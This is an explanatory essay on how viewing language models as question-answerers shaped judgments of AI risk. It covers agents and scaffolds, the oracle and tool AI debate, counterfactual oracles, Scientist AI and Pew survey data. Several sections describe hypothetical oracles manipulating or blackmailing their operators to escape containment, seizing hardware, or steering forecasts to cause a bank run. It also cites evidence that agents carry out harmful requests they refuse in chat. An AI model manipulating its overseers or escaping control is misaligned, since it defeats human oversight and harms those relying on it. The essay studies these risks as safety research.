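# How the Question-Answering View of Language Models Shaped Judgments of AI Risk

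## What the question-answering framing is, and how a risk judgment can be checked

A large language model is a computer program, built from billions of adjustable numbers, that produces text by predicting what comes next. Most people have used these models through a chat window, where they type something, get a reply, and decide what to do with it. That experience suggests the question-answering framing, which is the view that a language model takes a question and returns text, and that nothing happens in the world until a person acts on the text.

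The question-answering framing matters for judgments of risk because it determines which sources of danger people consider. If a model only answers questions, the worry is that its answers will be false or help somebody do harm. If it can also send emails or spend money, its mistakes matter even when nobody reads its output. Safety theorists argued about question-answering machines long before chatbots, under the names oracle AI (a very capable AI that acts on the world only by answering questions) and tool AI (one that computes and displays options without pursuing a goal of its own). Whether the framing misled anyone about actual language models is an empirical question. A mistaken judgment of risk is not enough to show that it did, because people can misjudge a technology for other reasons.

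### From predicting text to answering questions

Developers begin by training a base model, which only predicts text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens x₁, …, xₜ, the model assigns each of the roughly 50,000 to 200,000 tokens in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ). *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives an example in which a model, after the words "The study found that", might give "participants" 8 percent and "women" 6 percent, and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. In training, the software compares these probabilities with the token that came next in the text and adjusts the model's parameters to make that token more likely. To generate text, the software picks one token, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again.

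Given the text "The first person to walk on the Moon was", such a model will probably produce "Neil Armstrong". Shanahan (2022) argued in *Talking About Large Language Models* that the user has, strictly, asked which words tend to follow that sequence in the mass of public text, not who walked on the Moon. The model uses the same procedure to complete a sentence about fiction, such as one about Frodo Baggins returning to the Shire. The procedure gives questions no special treatment, so a base model may continue a question with anything that plausibly follows one on a web page.

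One simple remedy is to add a prefix that the user never sees. Shanahan's example starts with a description of a conversation between a human and a knowledgeable AI agent, followed by two sample questions with their answers. The user's question comes next, so the most likely continuation of the text is an answer.

Further training does this more reliably. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from OpenAI's GPT-3 and worked in three steps. First, they trained the model to imitate good responses written by contractors, using about 13,000 prompts. Next, the contractors ranked different outputs for the same prompt, and the team used these rankings to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and estimates, as a single number, how much the contractors would like the response. Finally, the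 team used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its outputs scored higher. The contractors preferred the outputs of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of a GPT-3 of the same size 85 percent of the time. They also preferred the outputs of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers) to those of the original with 175 billion.

OpenAI (2022) used the same method for ChatGPT but changed the data. Its trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the company converted the older InstructGPT data into dialogue. The question-and-answer style therefore comes from the data chosen to train a system that could already continue any kind of text.

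The question-answering framing also never fully described how people used language models, though it described the interface better. Among the customer prompts that Ouyang and colleagues sorted by type, 15 percent were question answering and 8.4 percent were chat, while 45.6 percent asked for a piece of writing. These customers were experimenting with an early model on OpenAI's test page, so the shares may not hold for later ChatGPT users.

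Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, pointed out that people use "large language model" both for the bare predictor, which does nothing until someone embeds it in a larger system, and for the larger system. A statement about what "language models" can do may therefore be true of the predictor but false of the system.

### One request, answered or carried out

The larger system can be a scaffold instead of a chat window. A scaffold is software that feeds a model's output to tools and returns the results to the model. In Barolo's example, the model receives a question about the weather in Vienna and produces a short structured text that names a function ("get weather") and a place. The surrounding application recognises the format, queries a weather service and adds the reply to the model's input. The model then writes its answer from real data. The model only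 produces text throughout this exchange. When the scaffold repeats this cycle towards a goal, the model and scaffold together are an AI agent. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes an agent as a model "using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop", and separates agents from workflows, in which a programmer has fixed the sequence of steps beforehand. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) formally defines an agent at time t as the model's parameters θₜ and a scaffold Σₜ, which jointly determine what the agent does, so changing Σₜ changes the agent's behaviour even when the model stays the same.

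Suppose someone types: "Find me a cheap flight to Denver on Friday and book it." The same model can sit behind either column below.

| Step | The model answers | The model acts through a scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Finding fares | The user searches, or reads fares that the model lists | The scaffold runs the search and feeds the results to the model |
| Choosing a flight | The user chooses | The model's output selects one, within the user's instructions |
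| Entering names and dates | The user types them | The scaffold fills in the form |
| Paying | The user pays | The scaffold submits a stored card, with or without asking |
| First sight of a wrong date | The user, before paying | Perhaps the airline; the user sees it at an approval step or in the confirmation email |

In October 2025, a reporter for Travel Weekly's *Agentic AI Turns Searches to Sales* used one product, Perplexity's Comet browser, both to search for flights and to book one. The search returned flights in conversational form. The reporter then told the browser's assistant to book one on the Southwest Airlines site and watched it select the fare class and enter the personal details. It paused for confirmation, as the reporter had asked, and then completed the purchase with a card already on file.

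Companies choose when an AI agent pauses for a user's approval, and their choices have differed. When OpenAI introduced purchases inside ChatGPT in September 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that users had to agree to each step. That autumn, ChatGPT's agent could book flights but handed control back to the user for payment. In June 2026, Visa put its payment network inside ChatGPT. *Visa thinks it's a great idea for AI agents to shop* (Ortutay and Sweet, 2026) reported that the company expected people to approve most purchases at first. Visa's product chief, Jack Forestell, then asked listeners to imagine that they had approved a thousand purchases and the agent asked, "Do you want me to just not check?" A person who agrees reads about each step after it happens instead of before.

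Errors do more harm under that arrangement. According to AARP, OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs for a *Washington Post* columnist in February 2025, when the same misjudgment in a chat window would only have produced a bad shopping tip.

There is some evidence, too, that a model's conduct in one column is a poor guide to its conduct in the other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, list four differences between answering a question about a situation and acting in it:

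- an agent receives long, messy streams of input in place of a short description
- it composes its own actions, where a questionnaire usually offers a few options
- it gets feedback over many steps
- its scaffold adds memory and prompts it to plan

They also cite experiments in which models that usually refuse a harmful request in chat often carried it out inside a scaffold, even without a trick prompt to defeat their safety training. They call this evidence preliminary, and it doesn't establish how large the gap between chat and scaffold is in general. But it is a reason not to treat a model's good behavior in chat as proof that it will behave well as an agent.

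### A short timeline

The date of a judgment decides which column its author could have seen.

- 2020: OpenAI releases GPT-3, a base model that outside developers reach through a programming interface.
- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT as a free research preview.
- March 2023: OpenAI adds plugins, connections from ChatGPT to outside services such as Expedia. In the company's demonstration, as ETCentric's *OpenAI Adds Browser, Plug-In and API Support for ChatGPT* described it, ChatGPT assembled a grocery order and then sent the user to the shop's own site to check out.
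- From late 2024: AI companies release agents that operate a computer through its keyboard and mouse.
- 2026: agents enter ordinary work and commerce. Alongside the Visa launch, Ortutay and Sweet report that Mastercard will let agents buy services for a business, with the example of a coffee shop whose agent pays web and advertising firms for a campaign.

### Turning an opinion into something checkable

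Opinions about AI risk often lack a date or a definite subject, so later events can neither confirm nor refute them. To check an opinion, we can restate it as a dated judgment that specifies who made the claim, when, about what kind of system, and for what period. We can then give it one of four verdicts.

- Right: events in the stated period bear the claim out. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) warned that models with tools might take "harmful or unintended actions", and the eggs are a small instance.
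- Wrong: events in the period contradict it.
- Right for its time but overtaken: the claim was true of the systems then in use and is false of later ones.
- Not yet testable: the period is still running, or nobody could say what would count as a refutation.

The verdict on a forecast can depend on how it is restated, as an example from travel shows. In late 2025 the trade publication PhocusWire reported the view of an industry commentator, Coletta, that direct booking with payment inside a chat "remains far off", with a long way to go before travellers could choose and buy the full range of tickets, extras and upgrades. The speaker and approximate date are clear, but the period isn't, because "far off" could mean one year or ten. Within months, AltexSoft's *Mindtrip Adds In-Chat Flights as AI Moves From Advice to Action* described a company selling flights inside a chat. The forecast was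 wrong if it meant that no such service would exist for years, but it is not yet testable if it meant the full range of travel products. Uptake needs a separate verdict from capability, and if Coletta's point was partly about customers, it still looks reasonable, because AltexSoft cites Expedia research in which only 8 percent of travellers were comfortable letting AI handle their bookings.

The kind of system a risk judgment describes matters as much as the judgment's date. OpenAI wrote in March 2023 that the only thing language models could do "out-of-the-box" was "emit text", and that following the instructions in that text required "another process". In 2026 this is still true of a bare model, but not of the products most people use.

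Hindsight is the main hazard in judging past claims about AI. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, interviewed 21 people about a hotel booking task around the time in early 2024 when Google renamed its Bard chatbot Gemini. ChatGPT could not then complete a booking from its own interface, even with the Expedia plugin. Anyone who said at the time that "current systems cannot do this" was right, even though agents could do it by 2025. The claim that "such systems will never do this" turned out to be wrong, and failed bookings in 2024 could not have established it. It needed an argument about what models of this kind can ever be part of. Readers who know what happened later tend to mistake the first claim for the second.

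Careful writers kept the two apart. In 2022 Shanahan denied that a simple question-answering system had beliefs, but added that he was not arguing that a system based on a language model could never have them. Others did predict that something would never happen. Atyab Bhatti, who co-founded a company that sells software travel agents, told Travel Weekly that he did not think the technology would ever replace human ones. Events can only disprove such a claim, so until they do, the verdict is "not yet testable".

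### What else could explain a mistake

Suppose a judgment does come out wrong. The framing is one candidate explanation, and it has at least three rivals.

The most mundane explanation is that early models really were limited, and people judged them accurately and then extrapolated. OpenAI's launch post for ChatGPT warned that the model could give plausible-sounding but incorrect answers, and might fail on one phrasing of a question but succeed on another. In March 2023, the travel news site Skift judged that efforts to use ChatGPT for booking had "not been very useful". Wang and colleagues found the chatbots so erratic that they showed participants a screenshot of a successful booking. Someone who dismissed AI agents after an afternoon with these products had evidence for that conclusion, and could have reached it without a misleading picture of language models.

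Fiction may also have shaped judgments of AI risk. Audiences knew HAL 9000 and the Terminator decades before they knew ChatGPT. Those characters might lead people to expect any capable AI to rebel, or they might make a polite chatbot seem harmless because it looks so little like a killer robot.

People also heard about language models from companies and the press. Barolo notes that firms have strong incentives to present models as conversation partners that understand and reason. *A Risk Taxonomy and Reflection Tool for Large Language Model Adoption* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes public hype about a "next-generation search engine". But OpenAI advertised flight booking as a use for ChatGPT less than four months after the launch, so its product announcements would not explain why anyone still thought in 2025 that chatbots could only talk.

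These explanations can overlap, and often can't be separated for a single opinion, but they predict different things. If real limits explain a mistaken judgment, it should change soon after the systems improve. If an image from fiction explains it, that image should appear in opinions recorded before November 2022. If company messaging explains it, people should repeat the companies' phrases and claims. The case for the framing is strongest where agents were already available and documented, but people still assessed the model as though a person would read every output before it had any effect.

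## Proposals for AI that only answers questions

The safety theorists who debated oracle AI and tool AI asked whether a hypothetical machine, usually one far more capable than any person, would be safe if it could only answer questions. They disagreed, and their arguments included claims about how people would build and use AI, which readers can now compare with what happened.

### The oracle

Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, analysed oracle AI in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012). An oracle looks safer than a machine that runs factories or bank accounts, because a bad answer has no effect until somebody acts on it, and because its operators can cut it off from networks. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

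The main difficulty is that answers also affect the world. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) imagined a machine that engineers have sealed so well that nothing gets out except its answers. A sufficiently skilled oracle might still use bribery, blackmail or feigned benevolence to persuade its operators to give it more control, which security specialists call social engineering. It might also give answers whose side effects eventually led to its release. Armstrong and O'Rourke mention informal games in which one person played the oracle and tried to talk a supervisor into letting it out, and succeeded surprisingly often. Games between people are weak evidence about machines, but they suggest that the supervisor may be the weakest part of the containment.

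It isn't obvious why a machine built to answer questions would manipulate anyone. *Superintelligence 15* (Grace, 2014) quotes at length an explanation from an older blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute (a small nonprofit that studied how to give a very capable AI harmless goals). Saying "7:30" when someone asks the time doesn't feel like pursuing a goal, but you glanced at a watch you had bought for the purpose, using skills you learned as an infant. Answering a hard question takes much more goal-directed work. The machine has to choose which information to gather and which lines of reasoning to follow, based on how well they lead to an answer.

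If the machine is also scored on its answers, anything that raises the score becomes useful to it. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) described some consequences, which the pseudonymous essayist Gwern summarises in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). An oracle might steer its users towards easy questions, or change the world to make it easier to predict. Steering users helps the oracle only if its reward covers later questions as well as the present one, but changing the world can raise its score even on a single forecast.

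Some questions could be dangerous even if the person asking means no harm. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported the Singularity Institute's work, proposed a test for designers of "seemingly safe" oracles. Suppose someone asks the oracle whether P = NP, meaning whether every puzzle whose solution is quick to check is also quick to solve. A machine trying to answer it might take over more and more hardware to finish the calculation. Tallinn wanted designers to name the mechanism that would stop it.

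An oracle can be misused even when it works exactly as intended. Its owners gain whatever advantage its answers can provide, and better engineering of the oracle doesn't address that problem.

### Tool AI

Tallinn put his test to Holden Karnofsky, who co-ran the charity evaluator GiveWell and had been asked repeatedly to assess the Singularity Institute. In a phone call and a long series of emails, published as Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), Karnofsky described a different kind of machine, modeled on Google Maps. Google Maps considers possible routes, scores them by distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it.

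Karnofsky sketched how a general version would work in a few lines of code, which amount to this:

1. Take a fixed body of data D and a fixed list of possible actions.
2. From the user's request, build a function U that scores outcomes.
3. For each action a, predict its outcome f(a, D) and compute the score U(f(a, D)).
4. Report the action with the highest score, along with its likely consequences.

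An agent differs only in the last step, where it carries out the action instead of reporting it. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) argued that programmers can choose the safe version wherever they can separate the scoring of actions from the last step. He thought they could do so with practically all existing software. His intuition, though he was "not highly confident" in it, was also that intelligence inherently involves considering and scoring actions before taking any.

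In the 2011 emails Karnofsky had called his machine a form of oracle, but a year later he insisted that a tool AI was different from an oracle. He took the oracle literature to describe an agent locked in a box, whose keepers must stop it from achieving its own goals. A tool AI, as he defined it, has no goals. He thought it might misunderstand a question and rank the wrong option first, but he saw no reason to expect it to deceive its users. He concluded that tools should be "our default picture" of how artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI that matches or exceeds people at practically every intellectual task) would work. He criticised the Singularity Institute for hardly discussing them.

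Critics told Karnofsky that scoring options well requires collecting data, which is a kind of action. He replied that a tool could treat its data as fixed and recommend collecting more when that would help. People could then stop reviewing particular steps, one at a time, as each proved reliable. This is sensible engineering, but it is also a way that a tool can gradually become a system that acts without human review.

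Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, criticized the four-step recipe. Google Maps doesn't check every route, and a general planner could not check every action, so it needs some method of finding promising ones. The recipe doesn't specify that method, or how the machine works out what the user wants, predicts the world, and explains its plan. Yudkowsky used the Rubik's Cube to show how much a planner might have to do. Computer scientists worked for about thirty years, inventing mathematics and running custom programs on computer clusters, before they could solve any position in at most twenty moves. A planner that outdid them would have to do original research and write its own code.

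The display step is no easier. The chess computer Deep Blue could recommend a pawn move, but it chose that move by searching a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a planner proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, nobody can confirm by reading the sequence that the protein will fold as predicted. The user can refuse a suggestion but has little basis for deciding whether to do so. Yudkowsky concluded that the instruction to "just make suggestions" was "just more English", meaning that nobody had yet turned it into mathematics that would do what it appears to describe.

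This criticism is a strong objection to Karnofsky's claim that making a tool transparent takes almost no extra work. It does less to show that a tool would have dangerous goals, because a plan can be impossible to check without being a trick. Yudkowsky gave an example closer to a trick, which he took from a reader's comment. A patient asks a machine for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The machine replies that death is certain and close, and the forecast comes true because hearing it makes the patient despair and die. The disease is then gone at no cost.

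### A forecast that causes what it predicts

A bank shows the same problem with numbers. On Monday an oracle must state the probability of a run, in which depositors rush to withdraw their money, by Friday. The oracle knows how depositors react to its forecasts:

- If it announces 50 percent or more, they panic, and the chance of a run is 90 percent.
- If it announces less than 50 percent, they relax, and the chance is 5 percent.
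- If they see no forecast, the chance is 20 percent.

The designers reward accuracy with a standard formula, S = −(F − o)², where o is the announced probability and F is 1 if the run happens and 0 if it doesn't. The best possible score is zero. Under this proper scoring rule, a forecaster gets the highest expected score by reporting the true probability. But that is guaranteed only when the forecast doesn't affect the outcome, and here announcing a forecast changes the probability of a run.

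| Announced probability | Chance of a run if depositors read it | Expected score if they read it | Expected score if nobody reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | −0.090 | −0.650 |
| 20% | 5% | −0.070 | −0.160 |
| 5% | 5% | −0.048 | −0.183 |

If depositors read the forecast, both "90%" and "5%" turn out to be correct. The oracle scores better with 5 percent only because an outcome with a probability of 5 percent is more predictable than one with a probability of 90 percent. That forecast also happens to be good for the bank. If a high forecast instead caused enough panic to make a run 99 percent likely, announcing 99 percent would score about −0.010. An oracle rewarded purely for accuracy would then do best by causing the run, even if it had no hatred of banks and no wish to escape.

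Armstrong and O'Rourke designed a counterfactual oracle to remove this incentive. With some small probability, an event they call an erasure hides the answer from everyone, and an automated system later scores it against what happened. The rest of the time, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero and only then read its answer. The reward is R = I·S(F, o), where I equals 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise.

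The oracle therefore receives a score only when nobody has read its answer. In those cases the chance of a run is 20 percent whatever the oracle predicts, so the last column of the table applies and the best answer is 20 percent. The oracle gains nothing by causing a panic, because a forecast that depositors can read carries no reward. It gains nothing by escaping either. As a worst case, Armstrong and O'Rourke assumed that at least one possible output would lead to the oracle's release and that the oracle was clever enough to find it. Their design still removes the reason to use that output, provided that nobody can tamper with the automated scoring.

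The drawback is that the answer describes a world in which nobody read it. When depositors see "20%", they relax, and the real chance falls to 5 percent. Armstrong and O'Rourke measured this kind of error by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. When nobody saw a prediction, each company earned a fixed amount. When people did see it, the company earned 70 percent of that amount plus 60 percent of the predicted figure. A company that would have earned 6 with no prediction therefore earned 7.8 after a prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero only on hidden predictions. For this company, the correct published forecast would have been 10.5, since 70 percent of 6 plus 60 percent of 10.5 is 10.5.

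The design also has practical drawbacks. The oracle learns only from erasures, which are meant to be rare. The automated system must be able to score the answer to every question, so asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if someone tests the treatment after an erasure. The operators must also go without an answer whenever an erasure occurs. If they turned to a second oracle, the first could anticipate this, and its answer would then describe a world in which people had read the second oracle's forecast.

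Armstrong and O'Rourke also proposed a low-bandwidth oracle, which may choose only from a short list of answers such as yes and no. This makes it hard for the oracle to hide a persuasive message in its answer, but it wouldn't prevent the bank run, because a bare "yes" could start one. Safe answers may also become dangerous when combined. If 5 bits is the longest safe message, two oracles might each supply half of a dangerous 10-bit answer.

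### Would people leave it at answers?

These proposals assume that people want to keep the machine to answering questions. Tallinn doubted in 2011 that this restriction would last, because someone could connect the oracle to a "trivial" master program that repeatedly queries it for the best next action and carries out the reply. His example was a program that queries the oracle for which data to send over the internet to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. He also expected rival owners to face enormous pressure to reduce the time their systems spent waiting for a person.

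Karnofsky partly agreed. Asked whether adding such a loop would be easy, he answered "Probably though not definitely." He based his confidence on people's behavior, writing that they do not connect software to something that acts until they are very confident it is safe. Google Maps, for example, doesn't drive your car unless you connect it to the car, and he called doing so "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". He worried more about an owner who would use the machine's advice to seize power. He suggested that he and Tallinn disagreed less about computer science than about philosophy and what people would do with such a machine, and that seems right.

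Yudkowsky thought that Karnofsky had the history of software wrong. Computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mix, factory robots move, and trading programs place orders, all without human approval. People notice the programs that talk to them and overlook the rest, and designers remove the human when the burden of getting human advice outweighs its benefit. Karnofsky could have replied that these systems met his condition of confidence in their safety because engineers had tested them on narrow tasks. The examples show that people will automate action when they trust a system, but not how much evidence they will demand first.

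Readers of Karnofsky's post made similar predictions. In the discussion thread *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012), one commenter listed autopilots, guided missiles and pacemakers, and concluded, "Tools won't remain mere tools for long." Another said that people already used agents, such as scripts that watch a server and send an email when something fails, and were unlikely to want fewer of them once the technology improved.

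Bostrom's 2014 book sorted the options into oracles, tools, genies and sovereigns. Genies carry out a command and then wait for the next, while sovereigns pursue long-range aims without waiting. In Grace's summary of the chapter, each type could more or less imitate the others, so the types differ in how people keep control of them rather than in ability. A genie could describe what it was about to do and wait for approval, much as an oracle would. Grace doubted that such a preview would often help, because the genie would have to condense a complicated future into a short description. It could highlight the part its user would hate only if it already suspected that the user would hate it.

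Gwern's essay made the fullest case that agents would replace tools. Half of that case is economic. If a person accounts for half the time a trading system takes to reach each decision, better software can at most double the system's speed. In general, a person who takes up a share h of the time limits the speedup to a factor of 1/h, so keeping that person sacrifices more speed as everything else gets faster. Keeping a person involved can also make decisions worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most moves themselves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later the human partners left most of the play to the computer, but still added a good deal by choosing among its suggestions. By around 2007, in Gwern's account, human mistakes increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as a misplaced mouse click. Users also check a tool's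 output less as they come to trust it, which weakens human oversight even where it formally remains in place.

The other half of the argument concerns intelligence. Gwern argued that an agent can always decline to act, so with enough training data the best agent should at least match the best tool. Where actions help, the agent should do better, because it can choose which data to learn from, how long to compute and which outside resources to consult. This is probably true, but the essay uses "action" broadly. Its examples range from a network giving more weight to one part of its input to a system conducting experiments in the world. A program can do the first and still only answer its user's questions. The argument is convincing about search and the use of outside resources, but much less so about letting a system act at its own discretion.

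Gwern also used Karnofsky's favourite example, Google Maps, against his argument. Google Maps only displays routes, but so many drivers follow them that it changes the traffic it is predicting, sometimes for the worse, much as predicting a bank run can cause one.

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, gave the most developed defence of AI without general agents in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He proposed that people would get very capable AI as a growing collection of services, each doing a bounded task such as translating, designing parts or planning. Because AI can also develop new services, the collection could eventually cover almost any task without containing a single agent that does everything. Agents would be one product among many. One section of the report is titled "AGI agents offer no compelling value".

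Drexler also answered the worry about manipulative advice. A system that chooses whichever message leads to the best result, counting the message's effect on the client's decision, can get better results by manipulating the client. A system can instead estimate the outcome of each option if the client chose it, and report those estimates. Persuasion doesn't improve these estimates, so nothing in the system's design favours manipulation. Drexler conceded that competition might still favour systems that produce "perversely appealing messages", and he expected AI services to bring many other risks, including help for bad actors and addictive products.

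Drexler and Gwern disagree about competition much less than they seem to, because they had different kinds of decisions in mind. Drexler saw little competitive incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI. Gwern's best cases for delegation are trading, chess and drone flying, where speed or error rates matter most and a person is a bottleneck. A company deciding which business to enter can wait a day for its board. It is still disputed whether many small delegated decisions eventually add up to a strategic one.

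### Where a language model fits

None of these writers had a language model in mind. Dario Amodei, who co-founded the AI company Anthropic a decade later, took part in the 2011 phone call and doubted that the concepts of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI would apply to what actually happened. It turned out to be reasonable to have the same doubt about the concepts of "oracle" and "tool" AI.

A base model is a poor oracle, because it is trained to predict the next token, and the most likely continuation of a text may be false. It also differs somewhat from Karnofsky's tool, because it has no list of actions with visible scores, and nobody can point to where in the network evaluation ends and reporting begins. The clean separation he wanted does exist at the model's output, where people decide what to connect the text to. An agent's scaffold has the same structure as Tallinn's master program.

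In September 2022, two months before ChatGPT, the pseudonymous writer janus proposed a new category of AI in the essay *Simulators*. On this view, a model trained only to predict text resembles the laws of physics, which govern how any starting situation develops but have no goal. The model simulates the characters in the text. A prompt that begins a conversation with an honest expert will produce something like an oracle, and one that begins a story about a swindler will produce a swindler. So an agent can appear in the output of a system that is not an agent. Gwern reached a similar view from experience. A note Gwern added to the 2016 essay explains that the idea that a tool might contain agent-like planning had seemed mostly theoretical until GPT-3, trained only to predict text, proved good at playing the part of agents.

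Hubinger and colleagues asked in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) how people could use such a predictor safely. The basic technique is to describe a situation in which the desired text, such as a journal article that solves a hard problem, would exist in the future, and let the model predict that text. But if the most likely author of a brilliant future article is an AI, perhaps one with harmful aims, a good predictor will write what that AI would have written. Another danger is that a prediction can alter the outcome it predicts, and the counterfactual oracle is a possible remedy for this. The paper's analysis is conditional on large language models working as pure predictors, which nobody had established.

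Chat models have moved further from that ideal. In training with human feedback, the reward depends on how a reader reacts, which the counterfactual oracle was designed to prevent. But the raters judged single responses soon after reading them, so this training did not directly reward long schemes or changing events outside the conversation. It did reward pleasing the reader, and evidence from actual conversations is needed to determine whether that has harmed people.

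### Scientist AI

After companies began building agents on top of language models, some researchers returned to the older idea. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed a research plan for Scientist AI, a system that would explain the world instead of acting in it. A world model would generate theories that could account for the observed data, and an inference machine would use those theories to answer questions. Each answer would give the probability that a statement is true or that an event will happen, given the question and its context.

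Much of the design addresses problems that earlier writers had raised. Bengio and colleagues would train the system to explain what people do and say instead of imitating it, because a system that imitates people may also learn to deceive and to preserve itself. They would fix the training objective independently of real-world events, so the system could not improve its score by influencing them. The system could also make its forecasts about an imagined world in which it does not exist or has no effect, which is close to what the counterfactual oracle does. They also expect the system to become safer with more computing power, because their training objective has a single best solution and more computation should bring the system closer to it.

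One proposal includes three uses for an AI that only answers questions. The system could help scientists form hypotheses and design experiments, and assist research on building more capable AI safely. It could also serve as a guardrail for agents by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that probability is too high.

Some objections from the older debate would apply even if the system worked perfectly. Tallinn's master program needs a reliable estimate of what each action would lead to. The system would provide that, so anyone who obtained it could build an agent around it. A malicious owner could also ask it harmful questions. Honest answers would not protect against either problem, and both call for control over who has access.

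Gwern's economic argument also applies here, and Bengio and colleagues partly accommodate it, since a guardrail is useful only if other people build agents. But a guardrail that checks every action causes delays and blocks some actions, so a company in a hurry has a reason to loosen it. Using the system this way also gives its forecasts direct consequences, because a high estimate of harm blocks an action without anyone reading the estimate.

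The counterfactual forecasts have the same drawback as in the bank example. They predict a world without the system, so they become less accurate about the real world as more people rely on the system. This hardly matters for research chemistry, but it could matter a great deal for elections or financial markets, which most need protection from self-fulfilling forecasts.

Finally, the safety argument is about the ideal solution to the training problem, while a real system would be a neural network that approximates that solution with limited computation. Yudkowsky complained that a reassuring English description of tool AI is a long way from an algorithm that behaves as described. Bengio and colleagues are much more specific than Karnofsky was, and they discuss the limits of finite computation directly. Only building and testing such systems can show how far the guarantees hold for the approximation.

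### Predictions that events can check

These writers seldom gave deadlines, which makes some of their claims hard to test. Restated as dated judgments, the main ones are:

1. Karnofsky (2012): advanced AI will by default work as a tool that displays options for people to consider, as he believed nearly all software did.
2. Karnofsky, writing to Tallinn (2011): people will not connect such a system to anything that acts until they are very confident that doing so is safe.
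3. Tallinn, writing to Karnofsky (2011): turning a capable question-answerer into an agent will take only a simple program that asks it what to do and does it, and competition will push owners to cut the time spent waiting for people.
4. Yudkowsky (2012): designers will usually remove human approval wherever it costs more than it contributes, and users will often be unable to check a capable planner's suggestions for themselves.
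5. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017): most capable oracles will have an incentive to manipulate their users through the content of their answers, unless their designers remove it.
6. Gwern (2016): customers will prefer agents to tools unless the agents are considerably worse, and people will check a tool's answers less as they come to trust it.
7. Gwern (2016): systems that can choose their own data, computation and outside resources will also be better at answering questions.
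8. Drexler (2019): general ability will come from collections of bounded services, with general agents adding no compelling value.
9. Drexler (2019): competition will give organisations little reason to transfer strategic decisions to AI, though it may favour systems whose messages are appealing in harmful ways.
10. Bengio and colleagues (2025): a system without goals can greatly speed up science and can screen the actions of agents, and it will become safer as it gets more computing power.

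## What the public pictures when it judges AI

Most people have never come across the arguments about oracles and tools. Their picture of AI comes from products, news and films, and surveys can show roughly what it includes. In February, the nonpartisan Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 US adults to name the first type of AI that came to mind. People answered in their own words, and Pew sorted the answers into groups.

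Chatbots were the most common answer in Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026), named by 29 percent of respondents. Another 8 percent named robots or science fiction, including films such as "The Terminator". Images and videos accounted for 7 percent, generative AI or language models for 6 percent, and search engines for 3 percent. Less than half a percent named AI agents, which companies had been releasing for more than a year.

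The chatbot is the most common picture, but most people named something else. Even with language models, search engines, virtual assistants and customer service assistants added, the total is 41 percent. Another 24 percent gave no answer or one that fitted none of Pew's groups. A first association also doesn't show what someone believes a system can do, since a person who says "ChatGPT" may know that it can book a flight.

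The way people use chatbots fits the question-answering framing better. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports from the same survey that 49 percent of adults use chatbots, up from 33 percent in 2024. The most common use is searching for information, which 42 percent of all adults and 86 percent of chatbot users do. Twenty percent of adults ask chatbots for medical advice. Thirty-eight percent of employed adults use them for work tasks, which could range from asking a question to supervising an agent.

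The same people were more pessimistic than optimistic about AI as a whole. Forty percent expected it to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, 16 percent expected a positive one, and 31 percent expected equal amounts of both. These forecasts can't be tested until 2046, but the pessimism would be surprising if a helpful question-answerer had put the public at ease.

### Worry before and after ChatGPT

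If chatbots reassured people, worry about AI should have fallen, or at least stopped growing, after chatbots arrived. Pew has asked in six surveys whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) gives the yearly results, and the full tables (Pew Research Center, 2026) add the dates.

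| Survey dates | More concerned than excited | Equally both | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The December 2022 survey ended less than three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few people can have used it much, so it serves as a baseline. The share of respondents who were worried had hardly changed since 2021, though the 2021 question was slightly different because it began by explaining that AI programs learn human tasks such as recognising speech. Over the next eight months, that share rose by 14 points, and it has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since.

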